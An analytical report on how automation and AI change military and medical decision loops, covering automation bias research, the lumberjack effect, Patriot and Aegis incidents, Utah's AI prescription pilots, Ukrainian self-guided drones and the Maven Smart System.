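An average also conceals how the team does on the cases the machine gets wrong, and those may be the most expensive ones. In a 2007 experiment, Rovira and colleagues separated these cases and varied the stage at which the machine helped. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, describe the set-up. Participants looked at a map of a simulated battlefield, identified the most dangerous enemy unit and chose a friendly unit to attack it. They had one of four kinds of help:

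- *Information automation* listed the possible pairings of friendly and enemy units, with facts such as the distance between them, but did not rank them.
- *Low decision automation* ranked every pairing.
- *Medium decision automation* showed the best three.
- *High decision automation* showed only the best one.

The help was correct either 80% or 60% of the time. When it was correct, all four kinds made people more accurate. Decision automation helped more than information automation, and the more it narrowed the choice, the more it helped. It also made people faster. When the help was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three kinds of decision automation but not with the unranked list.

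Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo attribute this to the work each kind of help leaves for the person. A person given an unranked list still has to judge each pairing from the underlying facts, but one given a recommendation can skip that work and may never think of an alternative the machine didn't offer.

The harm was greater when the machine was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60%. People who rarely see mistakes stop looking for them. A planning tool that produces valid plans 97% of the time, as the best one in DASH 3 did, might therefore leave its users less prepared for an invalid plan than a mediocre tool would.

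This doesn't mean that a less helpful machine is always the better choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people choose correctly 95% of the time with right advice and 40% with wrong advice, while the unranked list gives 85% and 75%. Advice then gains 10 percentage points when the machine is right and loses 35 when it is wrong. If *r* is the machine's reliability, advice is the better option when

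*10 × r > 35 × (1 − r)*

which is true once *r* exceeds about 78%. If each error that follows wrong advice costs twice as much, perhaps because it sends troops against the wrong target, the threshold rises to 87.5%. A designer who wants to use this calculation has to measure how people perform on the machine's mistakes separately, which many trials don't do.

*Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) reports a similar pattern among pilots. Ice on an aircraft's wing and ice on its tail can require opposite corrections, so a pilot who misjudges the problem may make it worse. The study had 27 pilots in three groups of nine: one group had no aid, one had a *status display* that showed the icing condition, and one had a *command display* that showed them what to do. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches in which the aircraft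 ran into ice.

Both displays helped pilots when they were accurate, but pilots with inaccurate displays did worse than pilots with no aid. Performance suffered most with the command display and with unfamiliar kinds of icing. Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be the better option in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

The status display did less harm, but still some, whereas the battlefield list did no measurable harm. This may be because the list left the raw facts visible, while a pilot can't easily look at the tail to check a report of ice. If so, the stage at which a machine helps is only part of the explanation. A machine's mistaken interpretation can mislead people almost as badly as a mistaken order if they have nothing to compare it with.

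### The lumberjack effect

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two *degrees of automation*. A machine has a higher degree if it does more of a stage, covers more stages or reaches a later one. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call the result the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

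Few of the 18 experiments reported enough detail to calculate effect sizes, so Onnasch's team ranked the conditions within each experiment and measured how closely the order of automation matched the order of results, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. More automation was associated with better routine performance (0.51) and slightly lower workload (−0.24). It was also associated with worse performance when the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34), and with poorer *situation awareness*, knowing what is going on and where it is heading (−0.29).

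The trade-off was steepest where automation went from analysing information to selecting a decision, roughly the boundary between Orient and Decide. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the degree of automation had a correlation of 0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. Onnasch's team suggested that people who choose actions themselves stay aware of the situation, so they cope better when they suddenly have to take over.

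The −0.90 figure is less reliable than it looks because it appears to rest on only two of the six experiments. Most of the six did not measure how people managed after a complete breakdown. The studies by Rovira and by Sarter and Schroeder are among the six, and both support the idea of a boundary, but they tested wrong advice from a working machine. A complete breakdown is usually easier to notice than wrong advice, but it leaves the person with the whole job.

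A larger experiment has since supported the basic trade-off. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students directed simulated air traffic. For half of them, the machine highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student had to judge which pairs would come too close and move one aircraft in each. For the other half, the machine moved the aircraft itself. Both versions dealt correctly with 24 of 30 conflicts and missed the same six. The students who had only highlighting resolved those six faster.

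The highlighted pairs included 18 near-misses that needed no action, so these students had to keep assessing flight paths throughout. This probably kept them in practice, which fits the explanation from Onnasch's team. Griffiths and colleagues also found that people resolved fewer of the conflicts the machine missed when they were tired or when their workload was higher than usual for them. People caught more of the machine's failures when they trusted it more than they usually did, so telling operators to be suspicious may not help much.

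### Does the effect hold for professionals?

Jamieson and Skraaning think the lumberjack effect may be a product of simple laboratory tasks. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. More automation improved routine performance in one of those four, worsened it in another and made no difference in the other two. Only one of the four has a figure for performance after a breakdown, and it shows no effect.

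They also had their own evidence from nuclear power. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, analysed an experiment in which licensed crews ran a full plant simulator. A computer system helped the crews carry out written procedures, with four degrees of automation from fully manual upwards. Situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Workload did not change, and neither did the crews' performance when something failed.

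Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, describe two other simulator studies with similar results. In one, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on failures, awareness or workload, although most participants were engineers working alone rather than operators in crews. In the other, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power while operators dealt with any system failures. The researchers searched the records for moments when operators had lost track of the plant and found 17 suspicious episodes, but concluded that the expected drop in performance had not occurred.

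Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues reply that the experiment with licensed crews did not test the lumberjack effect. The failure was a valve in the plant that did not close, while the procedure system, whose degree of automation the experiment varied, kept working correctly. More help from a working machine should not make people worse at handling a broken valve, and may well make them better. A test of the effect would have required the procedure system to stop or suggest a wrong step.

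Wickens and colleagues have other objections. The awareness measure asked operators how important various readings were, which a well-trained operator could answer without knowing what the readings currently showed. Each condition had eight crews, possibly too few to reveal a difference. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so there was nothing to compare with performance after a failure. The operators' own ratings of how hard it was to stay in touch with the procedure did follow the lumberjack pattern, as Jamieson and Skraaning's slides acknowledge.

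The reply is convincing about this experiment, because a study in which the aid never fails can't show how people cope when it does. But Jamieson and Skraaning are right that the original evidence came mostly from students with a few hours' training, and no later experiment in this exchange has properly tested how professionals cope with a faulty aid. Their result also suggests that a reliable aid doesn't necessarily weaken a trained crew's response to trouble elsewhere in the plant.

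There is slightly more evidence on professionals than their count of four studies suggests. The count includes Sarter and Schroeder's study of airline pilots, but only the pilots' routine performance. It leaves out the most relevant finding, that these pilots did worse with wrong advice than with no advice, especially when the advice came as a command. So it is reasonable to expect wrong recommendations to harm professionals' performance too. How much their performance suffers when a machine stops working is much less certain.

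### Patriot and Aegis

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. It can lead people to follow bad advice, or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. The best-known military example involves the Patriot, a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles and can launch interceptors at them with or without a person's approval.

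During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March one destroyed a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and on 2 April another destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. The software had classified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile, and the battery received no signal identifying it as friendly. The soldiers had about a minute to decide before the supposed missile would hit them, and they fired. They made the decision, but nearly all their information about the target came from the system that had misidentified it.

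A very accurate classifier can still raise mostly false alarms when nearly everything in the air is friendly, as it was over Iraq. If a battery tracks 1,000 objects, one of them an enemy missile, and the system always recognises the missile but mislabels 0.5% of friendly aircraft, it will report about six missiles, five of which will be friendly aircraft. A crew that knows only that the system is right more than 99% of the time will badly overestimate the chance that an alarm is real.

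In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), who spent decades studying the Patriot as an Army engineering psychologist, puts much of the blame on the Army, which had taught crews to react fast and trust the system without question. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), develops this point by comparing the Patriot with Aegis, the system that defends US Navy ships. Aegis can also fire automatically, but the Navy treats this as one mode among several. A ship's captain sets rules in advance about which targets the system may engage and when a person must approve, so automatic firing carries out a judgement the captain has already made.

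CSET's summary of the study concludes that organisations can use similar technology quite differently, depending on their doctrine, training, certification and everyday procedures. Any of these can build automation bias into the way people work. The summary adds that accidents can still happen even when efforts to prevent this bias succeed. The study's aviation cases support that caution, since the design of a cockpit contributed to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

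The comparison is suggestive, but the two systems operated under different conditions. In 2003 the Patriot batteries were on land, close to the fighting and beneath crowded airspace, while Aegis ships had a different job at sea, so the Navy might have had similar accidents in the Army's position.

In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. This was close to the opposite of automation bias, because people under stress acted on a false belief although the machine had the right data. Telling crews to distrust the machine would not have helped prevent the shootdown.

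*Machine Failing* (2024) examines both the *Vincennes* and the 2003 Patriot cases and puts more of the blame on how armed forces buy and develop software. It also describes an earlier failure in which a Patriot tracked incoming missiles less precisely because it had been running too long without a restart. Technical specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they did not expect soldiers to leave the computer on for so long. The crew had no reason to suspect the tracks on their screen, so better vigilance would not have helped. The people who wrote the software lacked contact with the people who used it.

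### Who is most prone to automation bias?

The accidents can't show how common automation bias is, because nobody investigates the many occasions when people rightly accept or reject a machine's advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) looked for it in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants tried to identify aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice from either a person or an AI system.

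People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to show automation bias, or rely too much on its advice. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. A short course that makes soldiers familiar with a system but doesn't teach them how it fails could therefore make automation bias worse. But the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to that of a trained missile crew.

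*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) examines this problem by comparing the general public with people at the US Military Academy. The military group had better calibrated views of AI and was less prone to automation bias. The paper describes this as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and argues that training in decision-making and in AI can reduce the risk. The result is encouraging, but the comparison can't separate the effect of training from the academy's selection of its students. Future officers in a study are also under far less pressure than the soldiers who had a minute to decide about the Tornado.

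Careful individuals may not be enough to prevent accidents. *What is Human in Judgment?* points out that the cause of an accident may lie in senior commanders' decisions rather than an operator's bias. An officer with well-calibrated trust can still be working under rules that require firing unless the target is proven friendly. The paper proposes laboratory experiments with whole teams, which would show how far orders and procedures can undo good individual judgement.

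## Does speeding up one stage speed up the whole loop?

Speeding up one stage shortens the loop, but usually by much less than the gain on that stage suggests. If a share *p* of the cycle time becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, then

*speed-up of the whole loop = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)*

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors.

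In an invented 60-minute planning cycle, Observe takes 10 minutes, Orient 20, Decide 20 and Act 10. Within Decide, the staff spend 19 minutes writing options and one minute choosing. A tool then cuts the writing to one minute, roughly the gain in the Air Force's DASH 3 trial. Here *p* is 19/60, or about 32%, and *s* is 19. The cycle falls to 42 minutes, so the loop is only about 1.4 times as fast. Even a tool that wrote options instantly would leave a 41-minute cycle.

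The 42 minutes also include no time for checking the tool's work. Staff who write their own options check them along the way, but they see the tool's options only once it has finished. If an officer then spends 15 minutes checking ten options, the cycle is back to 57 minutes.

| Minutes spent on | No tool | Tool, unchecked | Tool, checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Orient | 20 | 20 | 20 |
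| Decide: writing options | 19 | 1 | 1 |
| Decide: separate checking | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Decide: choosing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Act | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Whole loop** | **60** | **42** | **57** |

At 90 seconds per option, checking twelve options would take all 18 minutes that the tool saved. With more than twelve, the loop would be slower than it was without the tool, though the extra options may still lead to a better plan. Daniels (2021) warned of this problem in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, noting that analysis tools can give decision-makers more low-value information to wade through.

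Hand-offs also take time. In *Analysis of OODA Loop based on Adversarial for Complex Game Environments*, Lu, Ma and Wang (2022) model the loop's duration as the sum of four stage times, each including time to exchange information. In their model, cutting two minutes from each exchange would save eight minutes per loop, while cutting two minutes from the decision itself would save only two.

### One loop or many at once

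An organisation can start a second loop before the first has finished, so a 57-minute loop doesn't limit it to about one decision an hour. A tool can therefore shorten each loop without increasing the number completed per hour, or the reverse. Captain Sochia said after the MASH trial that his team could do five or six taskings in the time it once needed for one. That gain could have come from shorter loops, overlapping loops, or both.

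The slowest shared step limits how many decisions the team can complete. An officer who spends 15 minutes on each set of options can clear four sets an hour, so a tool that produces them faster than that only lengthens the queue. If five arrive each hour, eight will be waiting at the end of an eight-hour shift, and the last will wait two hours.

Someone facing a single incoming missile needs to complete one loop quickly. A staff working through a hundred targets may care more about how many it completes in a day. To complete more, it can add officers to check the machine's output or let some of that output through unchecked.

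### Utah's staged review

Medicine offers a recent example of the second approach. In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out.
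2. For the next stage, covering 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
3. After that, a physician reviews a sample each week.

The physician begins in the loop, at level 5 of the ten-level scale, but by the second stage sees each decision only after the machine has acted. In the third stage, the physician's workload depends on the size of the sample instead of the number of patients. The service has a commercial reason to reach the third stage, because its price starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*), which leaves little to pay for a physician's time on every case.

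Utah and the company also limited the machine to approved treatments applied to the skin and excluded severe acne. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the machine's recommendations in real cases.

An earlier Utah pilot, in which a system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, suggests that the time saving may come slowly. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes a plan for physicians to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, then a random sample of about 10%. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, after roughly three months a clinician still had to authorise every request, and the state had no robust evidence of benefits.

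The early results also show why the state might be in no hurry. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that over the first five months the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Without review, about 9% of the recommended renewals would have gone out against a physician's judgement. However, the sample was small, and the state's three-month update rated the reported disagreements as no more than "minor-to-moderate" risk.

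### What sampling can miss

Reviewing a random sample works well for measuring common mistakes but often misses rare ones. Suppose a system issues 5,000 renewals, five of which contain a dangerous mistake, and physicians review a random 10%. The chance that they see none of the five is about 0.9⁵, or 59%. There would have to be 22 such mistakes for them to have a 90% chance of seeing at least one.

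Checking every case at the start has a similar weakness, because the first group of patients is only a sample. If a system made a serious mistake with 1% of patients, physicians would have a 37% chance of finding none among the first 100. Finding no serious mistakes in those 100 patients only makes error rates above about 3% unlikely.

Mistakes may also cluster. A random sample can easily miss everyone with a particular rare condition, and a software update could introduce a fault just after the weekly review. Some errors don't show up in the records. If a patient forgot to mention another medicine, a physician reading the same answers as the machine may make the same mistake.

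Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy May 13 2026* (2026), from a US consumer group, objects that such designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous". That is accurate, but how much it matters depends on whether people can still act on a problem found late. A patient can stop using a skin cream after a physician spots a problem, but an air-defence crew can't recall an interceptor. Reviewing a sample of launches might improve the crew's next decision but wouldn't save an aircraft already shot down by mistake.

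### Acting again too soon

Even if review takes no time, a faster loop can give worse results. In 2005 the psychologist Berndt Brehmer proposed a dynamic version of the OODA loop that makes its delays explicit. An order takes time to have an effect, and news of the effect takes time to reach the person who gave the order. Someone who acts again before that news arrives is responding to a situation the first action has already begun to change.

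Suppose a wildfire commander needs eight more crews on a ridge, and crews take 30 minutes to arrive. A commander who decides every 30 minutes sends eight, and they arrive by the next decision. One who decides every ten minutes, and doesn't count crews still on their way, sees the same shortage three times and sends 24. Sixteen of those crews should have stayed at other fires, and if the commander sends too many back, the shortage will return.

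The faster commander could have avoided the problem without slowing down by counting the crews already on the road, and a program could do that counting. Actions already under way are harder to account for when nobody can predict their effect, as with a warning shot that the other side has to interpret. Waiting to see what happens may then be the only way to learn whether the action worked.

The speed-up formula should also include these delays. If the results of the 60-minute planning cycle take another hour to appear, the full cycle is 120 minutes. Saving 18 minutes on options then makes the cycle only about 1.2 times as fast.

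### The 2010 flash crash

Several fast loops can also disrupt one another. *Untying the OODA Loop* (White, 2026) gives the example of 6 May 2010, when trading programs helped wipe roughly a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes. The programs predicted tiny price movements and traded on them in microseconds, so no person could intervene in time.

US regulators later traced the start to a fund that was using a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders' programs bought some of the contracts and resold them rapidly to one another, which raised the volume. The higher volume made the fund's program sell faster, before the market had fully absorbed the earlier sales.

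This was the wildfire commander's mistake with several decision-makers involved. One program's Act became part of what the others observed, and their response signaled to the first program that it could sell more. Each program could follow its instructions correctly and still make the fall worse. None of them was designed to determine why volume was rising, which is part of the Orient stage.

The futures exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. The futures price stopped falling and began to recover.

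### Is speed the main advantage?

The argument for speed is that an opponent who moves first may leave the other side no useful decision to make. *The Evolution of the Loop* (2026), an article by James Giordano and Elise Annett for the US Army's Mad Scientist blog, argues that forces in heavily contested areas often have to decide within seconds or less. Forces directed only by people might be unable to match the tempo of opponents using AI. Lu and colleagues likewise hold that the side that judges and decides faster takes the initiative.

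This is clearly true of some tasks, such as intercepting a missile, where even a perfect decision is useless once the missile has landed. But Lu and colleagues' simulation of a tank battle is weak evidence for a general rule, because they set the thinking times themselves and assumed that the side with fewer tanks needs longer to think. With 500 tanks against 200, for example, they gave the larger force a judgement time of 0.3 and the smaller one 1.0. The faster side also had more tanks, so a win would not show that speed was the reason.

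Daniels, then at the Institute for Defense Analyses in the US, makes several objections to treating AI mainly as a way to speed up the loop. The first is that talking about outpacing an opponent's loop can lead planners to assume that the opponent thinks as they do and has similar information. An opponent that reviews its plans once a day may not notice that a rival now decides in ten minutes instead of an hour.

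Daniels also argues that the quality and timing of a decision can matter more than its speed. A force that rushes through its own loop may lose track of what its opponent is doing, and would do better to act when its advantage over that opponent is greatest. The tools can still help even if the force doesn't act sooner, because a staff that finishes its plan early can check it or hold it until the right moment.

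Daniels also doubts that a model of two pilots in a duel applies to large organisations, where many people work in interdependent loops that run at different speeds. If one team acts quickly on a mistaken report, other teams may build on the error before anyone corrects it. Some of Daniels's technical points are out of date, such as the claim that AI could recognise images only in very limited conditions, but the objections about opponents, timing and scale don't depend on what AI could do in 2021.

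### From a loop to "predict-act"

White, the deputy director of a strategy centre at the US Army War College, thinks the pursuit of speed is changing the loop itself. Machines first combine observing and orienting into a single act of recognition, as when an F-35's software merges its sensor readings into one picture on the pilot's visor. Next, they predict what an opponent will do. Finally, deciding becomes the bottleneck, and the system acts as soon as its confidence in a prediction passes a set threshold. White calls this last form "predict-act".

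The person then decides in advance when the machine may act, instead of deciding case by case. White says this already happens in Israel's Iron Dome air defence, and in Ukrainian drones that complete an attack on their own when jamming cuts them off from their pilots. Such a system can predict what will happen without understanding why, so an opponent who learns what triggers it could use false signals to provoke a response that helps the opponent.

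White wants commanders to prepare for this by setting limits before a fight:

- *Confidence thresholds* would be close to certainty in a "gray-zone" crisis, where hostile acts fall short of open war, and lower in fast-moving defence.
- *Circuit-breakers* would interrupt the system, and filters would alert commanders to signs of deception.
- *Restrained defaults* would make the automatic response to uncertainty a defensive posture or simply waiting.
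- *Red teams* would try to fool the system before an enemy does.
- *Cognitive audits*, held at random, would make staff reconstruct by hand the reasoning behind a machine's plan.

### Do limits set in advance keep judgement in the loop?

A threshold does contain a judgement about values. Let *W* be the harm of acting when the prediction is wrong and *M* the harm of failing to act when it is right. Acting is the better choice when

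*confidence > W ÷ (W + M)*

If a mistaken strike is 99 times as bad as a missed chance to stop a real attack, the threshold for striking should be a 99% probability that the attack is real. If a missed attack on a ship is four times as bad as a mistaken shot, the ship should fire at anything more than 20% likely to be attacking. A commander who chooses these weights makes the judgement in advance, as an Aegis captain does when setting firing rules, so has more time to think about it.

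A confidence threshold only works if the confidence score is accurate. Even then, a system that acts 1,000 times at exactly 99% confidence will be wrong about ten times, so a faster system that acts more often will make more mistakes at the same threshold. Deception is a worse problem, because a successful trick gives a wrong answer a high confidence score. Raising the threshold helps little if the score is high enough to pass the new one too.

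The two settings White proposes can also conflict. If a ship in a gray-zone crisis detects a fast-approaching object, which could be an airliner, the crisis calls for near certainty but the object's speed calls for a low threshold. Someone has to decide in advance which setting takes priority.

The five-second pause of 2010 is a good precedent for circuit-breakers, but the exchange could stop every program trading on it, and no institution can do that to two armed forces. One side's circuit-breaker stops only its own system, and an opponent might set it off deliberately just before an attack. Its effectiveness also depends on its trigger, which somebody has to choose without knowing what the next failure will look like. If the circuit-breaker hands control to a person who has lost track of events, they may have little chance to use their judgement.

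A reader commenting on White's article objects more broadly that the safeguards manage the machine's output, while Boyd's orientation determines which predictions seem plausible and which oddities anyone notices. The reader accepts that White's measures are necessary but also wants people to pause and ask whether a label is a fact or a probability and what evidence would most change their assessment.

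The objection seems right. Limits set in advance keep people's values and some of their knowledge in the decision, but only for the situations they foresaw. When a different kind of situation arises, nobody is in a position to notice unless the system stops and asks. That matters little when the danger is simple and can't deceive, as with the ground in Auto-GCAS, but it matters a great deal against an opponent looking for a case the planners missed.

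There is often time to pause. Adding two minutes to the 42-minute planning cycle would lengthen it by less than 5%, but a crew with one minute before impact cannot wait and must rely on judgements made earlier. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue that commanders develop this judgement through practice and keep it through experience, and that deferring to machines erodes both. If they are right, officers who have rarely made such decisions themselves will be worse at setting the limits. White's cognitive audits would give them some practice at following a machine's reasoning, but less at making a decision before the machine has suggested one.

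## How does the division of work change between the tactical, operational and strategic levels?

Attacking one vehicle, running an air campaign and handling a nuclear crisis all involve observing, orienting, deciding and acting, but the same division of work is unlikely to suit all three. The table describes the loop at each level by answering five questions, one about the whole loop and one about each stage.

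| Part of the loop | Question | Tactical: a drone attack on a vehicle | Operational: an air campaign | Strategic: a crisis between nuclear powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole loop | How long does a cycle last? | Seconds to minutes | Hours to days | Usually days to months, but minutes if an alarm reports incoming missiles |
| Observe | How soon does feedback come? | Almost at once, often on video | Hours for damage to a target, weeks for the effect on the enemy | Months or years, with several possible explanations |
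| Orient | How much comparable past data exists? | Thousands of similar attacks | Some, from exercises and earlier campaigns | Almost none |
| Decide | Who must answer for it? | The operator and the unit's commander | The campaign's commander | The head of government |
| Act | Can anyone reverse it? | Only until impact | Plans yes, strikes no | Statements yes, at a price; a war often no |

Quick feedback and plenty of past data let engineers train a machine and measure how well it performs. Estimating its success rate to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, can take about 385 comparable cases. A drone unit that makes 50 attacks a day could collect them in eight days. No headquarters will ever run that many comparable air campaigns, and the world has had far fewer nuclear crises.

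The last two rows of the table list reasons to keep a person in charge, and these reasons aren't always stronger at higher levels. A drone attack that kills the wrong person is irreversible, whereas a president can usually withdraw a threat. So knowing that a decision is tactical isn't enough to decide how much of it to automate.

*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal, describes how AI's job also changes within a single stage, Observe. At the tactical level, AI combines sensor readings and recognises targets under tight time limits, often inside the weapon. At the operational level, it uses reports from many units to help allocate forces and anticipate the enemy's movements. At the strategic level, it looks for slow-developing patterns in political, economic and military data, and speed matters much less.

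### How one level's Act becomes another's Observe

Hochfellner (2026), in *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, describes the operational level as turning strategic aims into tactical actions that fit together. This involves trade-offs that no single unit can see. For example, reinforcing one attack may win a local success but leave another short of troops.

Suppose a government orders its forces to stop an enemy's missile launches without widening the war. That order is the government's Act, and it enters the campaign headquarters' Observe stage. The headquarters assigns a launch site to a ship, and this assignment becomes part of what the ship's crew observes. The ship's strike then changes what the headquarters observes, and the headquarters' report on the campaign changes what the government observes.

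Each hand-off omits some information. The ship's crew may receive coordinates without the evidence that the site is a launcher, and the government may receive a count of destroyed targets without being told that some of them are in doubt.

The levels also run at different speeds. Johnson quotes Boyd's warning that the faster rhythm of the lower levels must work within the slower rhythm of the higher ones, or the organisation loses its cohesion. If AI raises the number of targets a government's forces strike from 100 a day to 1,000, but the government still reviews the campaign only once a day, a mistaken assumption can affect 1,000 strikes instead of 100 before anyone reconsiders it.

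### Drones that guide themselves in Ukraine

Ukraine's small attack drones show one way to divide work at the tactical level. A pilot flies the drone by watching video from its camera. Jamming can break the connection, and a tired or inexperienced pilot may miss. With self-guidance, the pilot chooses a target on the screen, and the software locks on to it and steers the last part of the flight.

The person still does most of Observe, Orient and Decide, and the machine takes over Act. Once the drone has locked on, the pilot can stop the attack only while the connection lasts. Self-guidance is most useful when jamming has cut the connection, and at that point nobody can stop the attack.

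The best-known figures come from *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank. It reports that self-guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from about 10–20% to about 70–80%, which let units use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The two claims are roughly consistent, because the average number of drones needed for a hit is 1 divided by the hit rate, or about seven at 15% and 1.3 at 75%.

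The figures come from a study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, who have a commercial interest in the results. The study was not a controlled trial, and a "hit" could mean landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target. The paper summarises the gain as three to four times, but its own ranges allow anything from 3.5 to eight. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones and built nearly two million drones of all kinds, so self-guided drones were still rare. If the military gave them to its better units or used them on easier targets, part of the gain would not come from the software.

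Even so, an improvement this large is probably at least partly real. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate that the military wanted AI guidance in at least half the drones it bought in 2025, and suggested that this would increase killing power twelvefold. The twelvefold figure seems far too high. If half the drones in a fleet are three to four times as likely to hit, the fleet scores 2 to 2.5 times as many hits as a manual fleet of the same size.

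Choosing a target is harder than steering towards it. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* classes target locking and guidance over the last part of a flight as specific, predictable tasks that can need little computing power. CSIS's interviews suggested that recognition software could detect camouflaged targets and lock on from an average of 1 km away, up from 300 metres. But a Ukrainian manufacturer quoted by Air Force Times in 2026 said automatic targeting would catch fewer than half of targets because they are camouflaged.

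This disagreement may explain why Ukraine automated the end of the flight first. Steering produces immediate feedback and thousands of recordings to learn from, while enemies deliberately make targets hard to recognize. In early 2025 people still decided what to attack, although the military wanted as much autonomy as would improve its results. Even in a widely reported attack near Kharkiv in December 2024 that used no infantry, people remotely operated the dozens of ground robots and drones.

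### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is the main US military software for finding and striking targets, built largely by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes functions that touch every stage of the loop:

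- *Observe*: Maven brings together drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, fed it 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around each possible target.
- *Orient*: a map shows friendly forces, enemy forces and civilians. Language models look for patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts interpret what an enemy intends.
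- *Decide*: once the user picks a target, Maven ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike it, with details such as distance, fuel and time to strike.
- *Act*: the user orders the strike in the same program and watches the result.

People check the machine's labels and order the strikes, so Maven is roughly at level 3 or 4 on the ten-level scale for the choice of weapon. Maven's largest effect may be on the hand-offs between systems. A Pentagon official said that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, estimated that analysts spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If Cukor is right, a tool that only put the data in one place could save most of their time.

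The most quoted evidence of Maven's benefit is a staffing comparison from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the system. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the corps' targeting team of about 20 people matched the performance of a team from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. Many people regard the Iraq team as the most efficient in US military history.

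A hundredfold saving in staff is too large to dismiss, but the comparison is loose. Probasco drew on interviews and watched one development exercise, and gives no speed or accuracy figures to show what "matched" means. The corps practised on prepared targets, some in simulations, while the 2003 team worked in a real war. The count of 20 also excludes the software's developers, at 21 or more companies, who kept improving it between exercises. The result is best read as evidence that Maven removes a lot of clerical work.

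Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 good decisions about targets in an hour, including decisions not to strike. If 20 people shared these equally and worked alone, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That may be enough to confirm that a yellow box contains a tank, but it is hardly enough to find out whether a building has changed its use.

Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. The recognition models have probably improved since then. Soldiers told Probasco's team that they once noticed an algorithm doing worse as the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. But the old figures show why a headquarters can save staff time with Maven and still need people to check its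 identifications.

Maven grew from a reported 20,000 users in May 2025 to more than 100,000 by September 2026, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). NATO's own version reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026. NATO (2026) announced this in an August notice, but *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026) traces the news to a press release from 30 June.

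The declaration means the software met NATO's requirements and NATO cleared it for use on its classified network. It doesn't show that commanders make better decisions with the software. In its main exercise that spring, NATO used Maven partly to automate the script and the opposing side's responses, which is useful but different from planning a campaign.

### AI in the 2026 Iran campaign

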